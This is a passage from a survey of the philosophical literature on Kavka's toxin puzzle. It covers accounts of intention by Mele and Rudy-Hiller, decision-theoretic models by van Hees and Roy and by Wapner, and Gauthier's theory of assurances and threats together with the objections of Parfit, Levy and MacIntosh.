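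Someone who wins the prize might still be irrational. Morauta describes Emily, who intends to drink the toxin for the sake of the prize while believing that she ought not to drink it. The scanner would detect her intention, and she would collect the million. Morauta thinks she is irrational because she intends something she believes she ought not to do. Her motive isn't the problem, since someone who intended to raise an arm with the same motive would not be irrational.

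Philosophers also disagree about how strong Mele's principle is. Mele means it as a limit on which intentions are possible, while Clarke, according to Rudy-Hiller, treats it only as a limit on which are rational. On Clarke's reading, a person could intend to drink while convinced that she won't try, but her intention would be irrational.

Even if Mele is right about the limit, his explanation seems incomplete. A person's beliefs about what she will do normally depend on what she intends. Claire had no particular reason to expect to see the film until her decision gave her one. The person with the vial might hope to do the same by deciding to drink and then expecting to drink because she has decided. Mele's principle rules this out only if she is already convinced that no decision of hers would last until the afternoon, and we still need to know why she would be convinced of that.

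### Must the agent expect a motive?

Rudy-Hiller answers that the agent can foresee having no motive for drinking. His principle is that an agent cannot intend now to do something later if she believes that she will then lack a motivating reason that could explain her doing it intentionally. A motivating reason is a psychological state that moves someone to act and so explains the action, whether or not it justifies it. The motive for a terrible crime, for example, can explain the crime without justifying it.

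This principle allows for intentions that Kavka's has trouble with. A man who thinks he has no good reason to go on drinking tonight can intend to have another whisky, because he expects his craving to move him to drink it. Under this principle, people can also form an intention without first working out an explanation, as long as they don't believe there will be none.

If someone asked the ordinary agent in the afternoon why she was drinking the toxin, she would have no answer, because the money has already arrived or failed to arrive and she doesn't want to be ill. According to Rudy-Hiller, Ted could answer that he had decided to drink it and had no reason to revoke his decision. Ted's intention itself motivates him, as a desire usually would. He can foresee this at midnight, so he doesn't believe that he won't try. Rudy-Hiller concludes that his own principle is more basic than Mele's.

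In Rudy-Hiller's view, the evil genius's curse only keeps Ted's intention to drink stable and does not replace his motive for drinking. He agrees that if the only explanation of the drinking bypassed Ted's agency, Ted could predict that he would drink but could not intend to. He compares the curse with an app that Myrna, an academic, uses to block her e-mail for several hours. The app lets her form reliable intentions about deadlines, even though she knows exactly what it does. But Myrna also has good reasons to meet her deadlines, so her case supports the claim about stability more than the claim that an intention can be its own motive.

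That second claim creates a problem. Rudy-Hiller accepts that ordinary people sometimes act from sheer wilfulness, doing something only because they have decided to. Someone who knew she was wilful in this way could at midnight expect to have the same motive as Ted, and the principle would then allow her to win. Most people would not expect to make themselves ill over a pointless decision. But if this is what separates them from Ted, the important difference is that they will have a reason to drop the intention and he won't, and the word "motive" adds little to that explanation.

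### The reason against drinking

Recent work also suggests that the illness deserves more attention. Semerani (2025), in the conference talk *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, rejects three common explanations: that rewards for intending are not real reasons for intentions, that people can intend only what they see a reason to do, and that intending involves believing that one will act. Semerani thinks people can intend to do things they have reasons against, and can intend for the sake of a reward when they have no particular reason to do the act. The real question, for Semerani, is the narrower one of why they can't intend, for the sake of a reward, to do something they have reasons against.

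The toxin and raised-arm cases offer the same prize, which is paid in full before the time for action, and neither act contributes to winning it. The only important difference is that drinking the toxin costs 10,000 and raising an arm costs nothing.

One plausible answer is that an intention has to last until the time for action, and the agent can usually foresee whether it will. Anna expects the dentist to hurt her, but her toothache will still give her a reason to go when the time comes. The person who means to raise his arm will have no reason to do it, but he will have no reason against it either, so he can expect his intention to survive. In the toxin case, the prize will no longer support the intention by the afternoon, while the illness will still count against it. A person who expects to respond to her reasons can see at midnight that she would change her mind, and if she foresees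 this, she is hardly settled on drinking.

This answer also explains why Ted succeeds, since the illness gives him no reason to change his mind. It still allows someone to form the intention if she is stubborn enough to drink the toxin just because she had decided to, and knows this about herself.

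## Can decision theory represent an intention that has effects of its own?

The person with the vial can foresee at midnight that she would give up her intention to drink before the afternoon. To represent her reasoning, a decision tree has to include her intentions as well as her acts, and van Hees and Roy try to build such a tree. Their agent is again ideal and makes the best choice at every choice point.

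### Intentions that only break ties

Van Hees and Roy start with an agent who already has two kinds of intention when she faces the tree. An outcome intention aims at a state of affairs, such as being in France next week, and they represent it as the set of outcomes in which she is there. An action intention, such as taking the plane to France, is a plan or part of one. Five postulates govern these intentions:

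1. She intends at least one outcome and nothing impossible, and if she intends two things, she intends them together. Someone who intends to be in Paris and to attend a Bob Dylan concert intends to attend a Dylan concert in Paris.
2. Her action intentions fit into a single plan. In the earlier coin example, she cannot intend both to take the sure 40 and to pick 100 after tails, because anyone who takes the 40 never reaches the second choice.
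3. At least one of her action intentions guarantees an outcome that she intends.
4. Her action intentions add up to a complete plan.
5. She intends a plan only if she also intends every plan with a higher expected value. Since nobody can follow two complete plans at once, she may intend only a plan that no other plan beats.

*Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) describes as contentious but defensible the principle that someone who intends each of two things also intends to do both. Philosophers who think that Bratman's video-game player intends to hit each of the two linked targets have to reject this principle, since there is no outcome in which both are hit.

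The third postulate is strict. Suppose the agent could win 200 after tails instead of 100, while heads still pays 100. The obvious plan is to toss the coin and pick the 200 if she gets the chance. But heads would give her only 100, so the postulate does not allow her to intend to get 200, only to intend to get either 100 or 200. Van Hees and Roy accept this, because a person can intend to buy a lottery ticket but hardly to win the lottery. The postulate is less plausible for skilled acts. A surgeon who succeeds nine times in ten can surely intend to save her patient, although she cannot guarantee it.

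The fourth postulate suits only ideal agents. Ordinary planners leave many details for later, but an ideal agent could make one decision about how to live and never need another, as the statistician Leonard Savage imagined.

Van Hees and Roy derive from these postulates that exactly one plan fits all of the agent's action intentions, and that this plan maximises expected value (Proposition 4.2). In their 2007 manuscript, the proposition cites Postulates 1 to 6 by mistake, since it needs only the first five. The discussion after it also refers to the postulate about expected value as Postulate 6, although it is numbered 5. The actual Postulate 6 concerns forming intentions and appears two sections later.

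In this model, intentions are useful only for breaking ties. Suppose that after tails the agent picks one of two envelopes, each containing 100. Two plans then have the same expected value, but if she already intends to take the left envelope, only one of them fits her intentions. Roy (2008), in *Thinking before Acting*, argues that intentions can help several people coordinate in much the same way. But the intention to take the left envelope doesn't increase the agent's payoff, which depends only on the path she follows through the tree.

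### Payoffs that depend on the plan

The results of some acts depend on the intention behind them. Van Hees and Roy borrow an example from Bratman in which two pilots both want to help their side win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, because the children's deaths will terrorise the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. A court is more likely to try Terror Bomber for war crimes, so the pilots' payoffs differ. Yet the obvious decision tree has only two branches, "bomb" and "don't bomb", and both pilots choose "bomb".

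Bratman distinguishes the pilots by asking what each would do if somebody moved the children far away. Only Terror Bomber would change his plan. Van Hees and Roy therefore add a chance point at the start of the tree, which determines whether the children are in the school. Terror Bomber's plan becomes "bomb only if the children are there", and Strategic Bomber's is "always bomb". When the children are there, both plans follow the same path through the tree.

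An ordinary payoff function, π(h), assigns a number to each complete path h. Van Hees and Roy replace it with ρ(h, p), which assigns a number to the path h together with the plan p the agent was following. A plan p has autonomous consequences if another plan p′ produces the same path h but ρ(h, p) and ρ(h, p′) differ. The agent calculates expected values as before, using the payoffs for the plan she is evaluating.

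The plan represents the intention imperfectly. Suppose that bombing the school with the children inside is worth 10 to Terror Bomber, a trial would reduce that value by 8, and wasting a bomb on an empty school is worth −1. The chance that the children are there is 0.99. "Bomb only if the children are there" leads to a trial, so its expected value is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. "Always bomb" does not, so its expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1 = 9.89, and he should switch to it. He would still be bombing the school to terrorise people, but he would escape the trial by changing only what he would do in a case that will almost certainly never arise.

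Van Hees and Roy leave open how to choose the right chance point to add, and they acknowledge that this may be difficult. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) offers a test based on what the agent values. Roughly, an agent intends an effect of her act if she would prefer some other act were that effect going to happen anyway. If the children were going to die whatever he did, Terror Bomber would rather save his bombs, so he intends their deaths. Strategic Bomber would still want to destroy the plant, so he does not intend their deaths. Terror Bomber cannot change his result by planning to act differently if the school is empty.

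### Forming an intention as a move

Payoffs that depend on plans are still not enough for the toxin puzzle, because the agent in these trees arrives with her intentions already formed, and the billionaire pays her for forming one. Van Hees and Roy therefore make forming the intention a move in the tree, an approach Verbeek had explored in 2002. The agent first chooses whether to form the intention to drink. If she forms it, she later chooses whether to drink. If she doesn't, they assume nobody offers her the toxin. She therefore has three plans, with the same payoffs used earlier for the puzzle.

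| Plan | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Form the intention to drink, then drink | 990,000 |
| Form the intention to drink, then don't drink | 1,000,000 |
| Don't form the intention | 0 |

In this tree, an agent can intend to form an intention. Van Hees and Roy add a sixth postulate, under which an agent who intends to form the intention to do something must also intend to do it. The plan "form the intention to drink, then don't drink" violates this postulate but has the highest payoff, so the postulate about expected value rules out the other two plans. No set of intentions satisfies both postulates. Van Hees and Roy conclude that the agent's preferences clash with the requirement that her intentions be consistent with each other, rather than with any one intention.

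Their Proposition 6.1 generalises this result to any tree in which the agent can form the intention to do an act *a* and later has to choose between *a* and another act *b*. For every such tree, there are payoffs for which she cannot satisfy Postulates 2, 4, 5 and 6 together.

The proof assigns a payoff of 1 to every path on which she forms the intention to do *a* and then does *b*, and 0 to every other path. Only a plan that includes both steps can have an expected value above zero. By Postulates 2 and 4, her action intentions together make up one complete plan. By Postulate 5, no other plan has a higher expected value, so hers must include forming the intention to do *a* and later doing *b*. The matching postulate then requires the same plan to include doing *a* at the later choice point. But a plan specifies only one action for each choice point, so it cannot include both *a* and *b* there.

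The proof assumes that the agent faces the choice between *a* and *b* after forming the intention, but the proposition doesn't state this condition. If she could reach that choice only by declining to form the intention, no path would include both the intention and that choice, and the construction wouldn't work.

The proposition establishes a clash for some payoffs, not all. If the vial contained lemonade that the agent would enjoy, the best plan would be to intend to drink it and then drink it, and she could satisfy all six postulates. The payoffs in the proof depend only on the path, so an ordinary payoff function can represent the effects of intending once intending has its own branch.

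### Which plans should the agent compare?

The clash arises because the agent compares all three plans at the start, which is questionable. As Kavka pointed out, someone who plans at midnight not to drink doesn't intend to drink. The agent could still end up on the path that pays 1,000,000 by sincerely intending to drink and later changing her mind, but she cannot plan to take it.

Suppose instead that she first strikes out every plan that violates the matching postulate, then looks for the best one left. Roy uses this order in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents* for agents with limited time. These agents discard any option that makes them too unlikely to achieve what they already intend, then choose among the rest by preference. In the toxin tree, striking out "form the intention to drink, then don't drink" leaves two plans, worth 990,000 and 0. She adopts the first, which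 is to intend to drink and then drink, and the clash disappears.

The problem returns in the afternoon, because van Hees and Roy's agent makes the best choice at every choice point. Drinking would now leave her with 990,000 in total and not drinking with 1,000,000, so she doesn't drink. The matching postulate doesn't obviously prevent this, because it applies to an agent who still intends to form an intention. By the afternoon she has formed it, and she only has to plan whether to drink.

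Van Hees and Roy could reply that people revise their intentions when something unforeseen makes those intentions unachievable, so an ideal agent with full information has no grounds for changing her mind. But the agent does have a reason to change her mind, and she foresaw it at midnight.

If she predicts that she won't drink, she can no longer count on the plan worth 990,000, which leaves only the plan worth 0. To get the 990,000, she would have to keep to her plan in the afternoon even though not drinking looks better by then. Defenders of resolute choice recommend doing this, but Proposition 6.1 doesn't imply that she should or that she shouldn't.

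The tree also lets the agent form the intention simply by choosing that branch, which Kavka and Hieronymi deny she can do. The branch could instead represent trying to form the intention, followed by a chance point for whether she succeeds. But her probability of success would depend on what she expects to do later, and would be close to 1 if she expected to drink and close to 0 if she didn't. An ordinary decision tree can't represent this, because the probability at a chance point can't vary with her plan for the afternoon.

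### A model without a second choice

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, reduces the puzzle to a single calculation. In his version, the billionaire makes the offer on Monday. On Tuesday the agent states whether she intends to drink the toxin on Thursday, and a lie detector tests her statement. The detector's sensitivity, Psen, is the probability that it recognises a lie as a lie. Its specificity, Pspec, is the probability that it recognises a true statement as true. M is the value of the prize and T is the cost of the illness. The agent has four options, with these expected values:

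| | States her intention truthfully | Lies about her intention |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | Pspec × M − T | Psen × M − T |
| Intends not to drink | (1 − Pspec) × M | (1 − Psen) × M |

An agent who intends to drink can win even if she lies about it, because a detector that catches the lie reveals her real intention. But an agent who intends not to drink wins only if the detector makes a mistake.

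Wapner sets the prize M at 1,000,000, the illness T at 100,000, the detector's sensitivity Psen at 0.8 and its specificity Pspec at 0.9. Intending to drink is then worth 800,000 if she tells the truth and 700,000 if she lies. Intending not to drink is worth 100,000 if she tells the truth and 200,000 if she lies. She should therefore intend to drink and say so. This holds even if the detector is not very accurate. If its sensitivity and specificity both equal P, intending to drink is better whenever P is greater than 1/2 + T/(2M), which is 0.55 here.

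Wapner thinks the model fails because a rational person cannot take the option it recommends. For the reason Kavka gave, she cannot honestly intend on Tuesday to drink on Thursday. Her best remaining option is to claim that she intends to drink and hope the detector misses the lie. Wapner compares her to a golfer whose injury prevents him from following through. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it cannot affect the ball's flight, but a golfer who knows he cannot follow through cannot swing properly.

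Much of the trouble comes from this particular model, although Wapner draws a general lesson about the limits of mathematical models of mental states. Both options for an agent who intends to drink subtract T, so in the model she always drinks and has no choice to make on Thursday. In effect, Wapner excludes "intend to drink, then don't drink" before calculating. If he had included it, telling the truth and then not drinking would have been worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, more than any of his four options. Van Hees and Roy's tree is just as mathematical, and its second choice point shows where the recommendation fails.

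### Separating the intended act from the actual one

Intentions can also be modelled without a branch for intending. In *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016) give each player an intended strategy and an actual strategy, and let the payoffs depend on both. The players' intentions are in equilibrium if, assuming everyone knows them, no player would do better by departing from her own.

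Their model covers games in which people care about what others expect of them. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) discusses the wider field, in which preferences depend directly on someone's beliefs. In one such game, a man prefers to be timid unless he thinks his friends expect him to be bold. If they are certain he will be timid, timidity gives him 3 and boldness 2. If they are certain he will be bold, boldness gives him 1 and timidity 0. Both intentions are therefore equilibria, just as the rule "do X if and only if I intend X" had two solutions.

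Other games have no equilibrium. Suppose a player wants to surprise an opponent who always knows what she intends. Whatever she intends, she would do better to do something else, much as in the rule "do X if and only if I do not intend X". Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that some games have no equilibrium even if players can choose at random.

This test gives exactly one equilibrium in the toxin puzzle. If the agent's intention is fixed as intending to drink, drinking gives her 990,000 and not drinking gives her 1,000,000, so she does better by not drinking. If it is fixed as intending not to drink, drinking gives her −10,000 and not drinking gives her 0, so she does as she intends. The equilibrium is therefore to intend not to drink and not to drink, with a payoff of 0.

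Kőszegi (2009), in *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium*, imposes a similar condition on an agent who gets part of her payoff from anticipating what will happen. What she does, given her past beliefs, must be consistent with those beliefs. Kőszegi finds that such an agent may be inconsistent over time even if her preferences are the same in every period. Similarly, the person with the vial ranks money and illness the same way at midnight and in the afternoon, yet by the afternoon she would abandon the plan she would like to have made at midnight.

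Bjorndahl and colleagues' test holds the intention fixed while the agent considers a different act. This fits the afternoon, when she has already earned the reward for her intention. But the test also assumes that she should then do whatever is best given that intention, and someone who thinks she should stand by a worthwhile plan will not accept 0 as the answer.

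## Do the good effects of an intention make it rational to carry it out?

In the toxin puzzle, intending to drink has good effects and drinking has only bad ones, but doing both leaves the agent far better off than doing neither. She should intend to drink if we judge by the effects of the intention, or of the intention and the act together, but she should not drink if we judge only by the effects of the act.

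An agent cannot decide whether to carry out an intention simply by adding up the intention's effects, because she gets the good ones only if she expects to follow through. If she is rational and knows herself, she will expect to follow through only if she thinks doing so will be rational, and whether it will be rational is the question she was trying to answer.

The philosopher David Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, finds the same circle in a story he adapts from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week or so later. Both will do better if they harvest together. She will help him if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return, and she can tell whether he is sincere. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't care how she fares. Once she has helped him, helping her will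 take effort and bring him no benefit. Both of them know this, so he cannot sincerely assure her that he will help, and they harvest alone.

Gauthier rejects the defence that the farmer has done as well as a rational person can. He argues that rationality doesn't limit what people can do in the way that their physical capacities do. The farmer is able to help, and would if he thought he had good enough reason. If his reasons come from his aim of having his life go well, it is troubling that acting on them leaves him worse off than he needed to be.

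Gauthier also rejects two compromises. The farmer might grant that the benefits of the whole course give him a reason to help, but think it weaker than his reason to save himself the effort. He would then foresee that he won't help, so he still couldn't sincerely give the assurance. Or he might give those benefits more weight now and less after the neighbour has helped. But he would know about the change in advance, so the assurance would again be insincere. To give it sincerely, he has to believe that the course as a whole will still provide the better reason when his turn comes.

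### Judging dispositions by their effects

In his earlier work, Gauthier tried to break the circle by starting from the effects of having an intention. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out Gauthier's argument as it applies to Kavka's case of nuclear deterrence, in which a leader wants only to minimize total harm. In an invented example, an attack would do 100 units of harm, and retaliation would add 50. The chance of an attack is 0.9 if the leader doesn't intend to retaliate and 0.1 if she does. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 100 = 90 without the intention and 0.1 × 150 = 15 with it, assuming she would carry it out.

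Gauthier inferred that it is rational to form the intention to retaliate. He also held that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so he concluded that retaliating would also be rational if the attack came. On this view, an act is rational if it expresses a disposition it was best for the agent to adopt, even when the act itself is a pure loss.

According to MacIntosh, the philosopher Mark Vorobej accepted Gauthier's view that acts inherit their rationality from dispositions, but concluded that retaliating would be irrational by that standard. After an attack, a disposition to retaliate leads to 150 units of harm and a disposition to hold back leads to 100, so the leader's disposition to retaliate is no longer the best one to have. Since she can foresee this, she cannot rationally intend to retaliate.

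Gauthier answered that the leader had already allowed for the risk of failure when she formed the intention, and that the intention would deter nobody if she were the kind of person to drop it. MacIntosh thinks the same problem then arises about what kind of person to be, because before the attack it is best to be someone who stands by old dispositions, but afterward it is best to be someone who reconsiders them.

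### Judging ways of deliberating

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier instead judges ways of deliberating, and counts one as rational if using it does the most to make the agent's life go well. Its effects include the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends. The farmer can give a sincere assurance, and so get help bringing in his crops, if he is prepared to honour worthwhile assurances, but not if he decides every act by its subsequent payoff.

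An opponent could accept all this and still say that the farmer acts irrationally by helping, since a way of deliberating can be useful even if it leads to irrational acts, just as a belief can be useful even if it is false. Gauthier rejects the comparison because the truth of a belief doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, and he sees no similar standard that determines which acts are rational before we ask how people should deliberate.

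His own account relies on a relation he calls intentional compatibility. An act is intentionally compatible with an agent's earlier acts if she could have done those while consciously intending to do this one. Someone could buy a ticket to Boston while intending to stay at home, so staying at home is compatible with the purchase. But the farmer could not have sincerely assured his neighbour of his help while intending to withhold it, so withholding it is incompatible with the assurance.

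A simple rule would tell agents to do only what is compatible with their earlier acts, but Gauthier thinks this is too strict. Suppose an agent sincerely promises to meet someone tomorrow, whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would barely inconvenience the other person, it is rational to miss it. The agent might therefore relax the rule so that only rational earlier acts restrict him. But suppose he offers $100 for an object when he should have known that the owner would accept $50. Because the offer was not fully rational, the relaxed rule would let him take the object and refuse to pay. An owner who knew he reasoned this way would be foolish to deal with him.

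Gauthier's solution is to compare honouring an assurance with having given none. If the agent expects to be at least as well off by honouring it, she should choose the best act compatible with it. If she expects to be worse off, the assurance was foolish and she should do whatever is now best. That could still mean keeping her word, for instance to protect her reputation.

The following table applies this test to the $100 offer, with invented values for the object.

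| | Object worth $130 to the buyer | Object worth $80 to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no offer | 0 | 0 |
| Offers $50 and pays | 80 | 30 |
| Offers $100 and pays | 30 | −20 |
| Offers $100 and doesn't pay | 130 | 80 |

A buyer who values the object at $130 should pay the $100, because she gains $30 compared with making no offer. It doesn't matter that a lower offer would have gained her $80. A buyer who discovers that the object is worth only $80 to her may refuse to pay. The owner therefore still has a milder form of the earlier worry, since he has to trust that the buyer has not overestimated the object's value to her.

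Gauthier thinks the agent in the toxin puzzle should drink, because she has 990,000 if she does and would have had nothing if she had never formed the intention. He finds it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink". He asks us to suppose that she could have someone tie her to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, most people would agree that the million was worth a bad night as well as a day's illness. Making up her mind to drink would earn the same money without the bad night, so Gauthier thinks that must be rational too.

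His opponent can agree with much of this, including that it may well be very valuable to be that sort of person. But a woman tied to a couch doesn't decide to drink anything in the morning, so her case leaves open whether someone who isn't tied up should drink.

### Why threats fare worse than assurances

Gauthier's test has a surprising consequence for threats, which he illustrates with two farmers who maintain a lane together. One decides to stop, reasoning that the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The other threatens to let it fall into ruin. He would most like to share the work, but he would rather do it all himself than have no usable lane.

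If his neighbour ignores the threat, carrying it out gives him his worst result, whereas if he had never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. Carrying it out therefore fails the test, and if he knows this beforehand, he cannot sincerely make the threat. The same applies to the nuclear leader, who would cause 150 units of harm by retaliating but would have suffered at most 100 if she had never formed the intention. For this reason, Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence.

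Assurances do better than threats because the agent has already benefited by the time he has to make a sacrifice to carry them out. The farmer who gives an assurance faces that sacrifice only after his neighbour has helped him, whereas the farmer who makes a threat faces it only if the threat has failed.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, doubts that this difference matters so much. Someone who honours an assurance also gives up an advantage when he acts, since the farmer would do better still by staying at home. The farmer is still better off than if he had given no assurance, but MacIntosh asks why this should decide which intentions are rational when expected utility favours the threat. In the numerical example, a leader who refuses to threaten accepts 90 units of expected harm when she could have cut it to 15. He suggests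 that under Gauthier's later theory, agents should in effect guard against the worst result when they form intentions, whereas under his earlier theory they should maximise expected utility.

Gauthier accepts that carrying out some threats is rational when they are part of a policy. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. The policy has gained the firm 500 by discouraging price cuts, and retaliating now would cost 80. The firm would still be 420 better off than without the policy, so retaliating passes the test. But the policy cannot include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would be disastrous for the agent to carry out if it failed to deter. The agent would then lose more than the policy had ever gained, however unlikely the failure had seemed.

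### Assurances that involve risk

Some assurances have the same weakness as threats. In another of Gauthier's examples, the farmer who needs help first doesn't know how much he will gain from it. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to him. If both farmers help, he has a 0.8 probability of a result worth 8 and a 0.2 probability of one worth 0, for an expected value of 6.4. Assuring his neighbour that he will return her help therefore seems sensible.

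If he is unlucky, however, helping her will leave him with 0, which is worse than the 5 he would have had without the assurance. By Gauthier's test, he should then break his word, so the most he can sincerely promise is to help if he is lucky. Joint harvesting is worth 10 to his neighbour, and helping him without getting help back is worth 0. His conditional assurance is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, and she refuses because harvesting alone is worth 9. An unconditional assurance would have made them both better off in expectation.

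The farmer could avoid the difficulty by adopting a policy of giving such assurances, provided he gives enough of them for the gains in good years to make up for the losses in bad ones. This does not help a farmer who faces the choice only once.

Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, argues that risky assurances are a general problem for theories that judge a plan by whether the agent is better off for having acted on it. She considers whether defenders of these theories could adopt her Chance Benefit Thesis, that a chance of benefit is itself a benefit. The unlucky farmer could then say that he did get a benefit from his assurance, a 0.8 chance of a good result.

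This repair may justify too much. A leader whose threat failed to prevent an attack also had a good chance of preventing it. If that chance counts as a benefit she has already received, it could justify retaliating, and perhaps even carrying out an apocalyptic threat. It is also unclear what the chance is worth to the farmer once he has lost, just as having had a chance of winning the lottery doesn't help someone with a losing ticket pay her debts.

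### Rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit argues that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition but irrational to act on it. He finished the paper in 1994 and directed it at Gauthier's view of dispositions, without trying to take account of Gauthier's most recent work at the time.

Parfit imagines being on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. Neither can hide his dispositions from the other. Parfit can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he manages to do so. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit gives him a coconut. Parfit knows that if he refuses, they will both die.

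He uses the case to test three principles about when it is rational to act on a disposition:

- **Principle A:** The agent acquired the disposition because she reasonably believed that it would make her life go better.
- **Principle B:** The agent has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make her life go better.
- **Principle C:** The agent has reason to believe that having the disposition is making her life go better now.

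Under principle A, Parfit should refuse to give up the coconut and die, a conclusion Gauthier once accepted. Gauthier later adopted principle B, which avoids this conclusion because the fatal threat shows that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. Parfit then changes the story so that he would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has made his life go better overall, so principle B still implies that he should keep the coconut and die, even though he is about to be rescued.

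Principle C gives the sensible answer, since the disposition is no longer doing him any good. But the principle also removes Gauthier's defence of keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are making an agreement, but it is no longer in their interests if they can later break the agreement quickly and in secret.

| | Coconut threat | Coconut threat, after the disposition has saved his life | Promise he could secretly break |
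|---|---|---|---|
| Principle A | Refuse | Refuse | Keep it |
| Principle B | Hand it over | Refuse | Keep it |
| Principle C | Hand it over | Hand it over | Break it |

The second coconut case also seems to be a problem for Gauthier's 1994 account of policies. If Parfit had never adopted the policy of ignoring threats, he would already be dead. Sticking to the policy now leaves him no worse off than that, so doing so passes Gauthier's test, even though he could hand over the coconut and go home.

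Parfit takes his other main case from the economist Thomas Schelling. In it, a robber threatens to kill Parfit's children unless he opens his safe, and may kill the whole family even if he does. Parfit rationally takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

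Gauthier replied that these acts are useful, because they convince the robber that Parfit is immune to threats. Parfit therefore adds that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Burning them still results from a disposition that is good for him to have, so on Gauthier's earlier view it would be rational, which is very hard to believe.

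Gauthier's 1994 test doesn't have this result. Parfit could have taken the drug while hoping and intending to leave his manuscripts alone, so sparing them is compatible with what he did before. But Gauthier's more general claim, that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go best, still faces an objection, because deliberating like a madman may be the most useful way to deliberate while the robber is in the house.

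David Lewis had made a related objection about deterrence. He accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that retaliating would be rational. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit points out that the policy can succeed through the intention alone, and that the acts are an unwelcome side effect. The same is true in the toxin puzzle, where the intention to drink the toxin is enough to win the prize.

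### Kagan's dilemma

Gauthier's case for his theory of dispositions (G) depends heavily on the benefits of accepting it. He originally started from the standard self-interest theory (S), according to which an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. He argued that people who believed G would do better, so according to S it would be rational for them to believe G. Parfit reports an objection to this kind of argument from the philosopher Shelly Kagan.

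The argument fails whether or not S is true. Kagan pointed out that S and G cannot both be true, so if S is true, G is false. If S is false, G might be true, but the advice of a false theory gives it no support.

Gauthier later dropped S as a premise and argued for his view directly. Parfit thinks this argument needs the further premise that if it is in our interests to believe certain acts are rational, this belief is true. Gauthier rejects that premise. He imagines a demon who rewards people for various beliefs about rationality, and he agrees that a rewarded belief could be false. Parfit adds that the demon might reward the belief that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie.

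*Assure and Threaten* gives a partial answer. Gauthier argues there that if one account of rational deliberation defeats the agent's own aim and another doesn't, we should prefer the one that doesn't. He doesn't claim that his opponent's theory is inconsistent. His argument is about which theory best fits the idea that reasons serve an agent's aims, so it doesn't assume that useful beliefs are true.

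Parfit denies that a theory is at fault if following it defeats the agent's aim in this way. If someone rewarded people for reasoning badly about ordinary facts, we would not conclude that bad reasoning had become good. He thinks that people can likewise be penalized for acting rationally. Gauthier must reply that the two cases differ, because reasoning about facts aims at truth and reasoning about action aims at the agent's good. This is their earlier disagreement about whether acts have a standard of their own, and neither philosopher has an argument that the other must accept.

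### Can an intention supply its own reason?

A common objection to Gauthier is that people cannot create a reason to do something just by intending to do it. If they could, anyone could justify a pointless act by first deciding on it. Philosophers call creating a reason in this way bootstrapping. Intentions can create reasons indirectly, as when someone who intends to travel buys a ticket that would be wasted if she stayed home. But the person with the vial has changed nothing that would make drinking worthwhile.

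Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, objects to the principle that if it is rational to intend an act in certain circumstances, it is rational to do it when they arise. Intending to drink the toxin is rational because forming the intention wins the million. Drinking it wins nothing, so Levy sees no reason to think that drinking is rational too. He also considers whether the intention could count as a promise to oneself. He thinks such a promise would at most oblige the agent to look after her own interests, and by the afternoon she does that better by not drinking.

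Gauthier has a good reply to the simplest form of the objection. In his view, not every intention gives an agent a reason to act. A foolish assurance gives her none, and a decision to do something pointless fails his test because she would have been better off without it. The reason to drink the toxin comes from the benefits of a course of action that includes drinking it.

Levy's main criticism is of this step from the course to the act. He grants that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course than doing neither, and he accepts Gauthier's point that nobody can adopt the course of intending to drink and then changing her mind. But a course can be better than its alternative even if one part of it is worse than the alternative to that part. Gauthier judges the course by comparing its outcome with that of the other available course. Levy argues that we should judge drinking the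 same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, which is better.

This puts the burden of proof on Gauthier, but it doesn't prove that drinking is irrational. Outcomes could be the right standard for courses of action but not for each step alone. Gauthier can also explain why he treats steps differently, since someone who judges every step alone can never begin the better course. Levy replies that this makes it useful to believe that the course justifies the step, but a useful belief may be false. To go further, Gauthier would also have to overcome Parfit's objection.

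### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's 1994 theory doesn't even escape the problem of the outdated disposition. The farmer's intention to return his neighbour's help is useful until she has helped him. After that, an intention to stay at home would be more useful, and MacIntosh thinks the theory allows the farmer to switch to it. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. The neighbour can foresee the change, so she won't help.

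Gauthier's test, as he states it, does not let the farmer revert so easily, because staying at home is incompatible with his assurance. But Gauthier recommends the test on the grounds that using it makes a person's life go better, and it no longer does so for the farmer once his crops are in. MacIntosh attributes the problem to the farmer's desires, which stay the same throughout and always favour whatever is best from that moment on.

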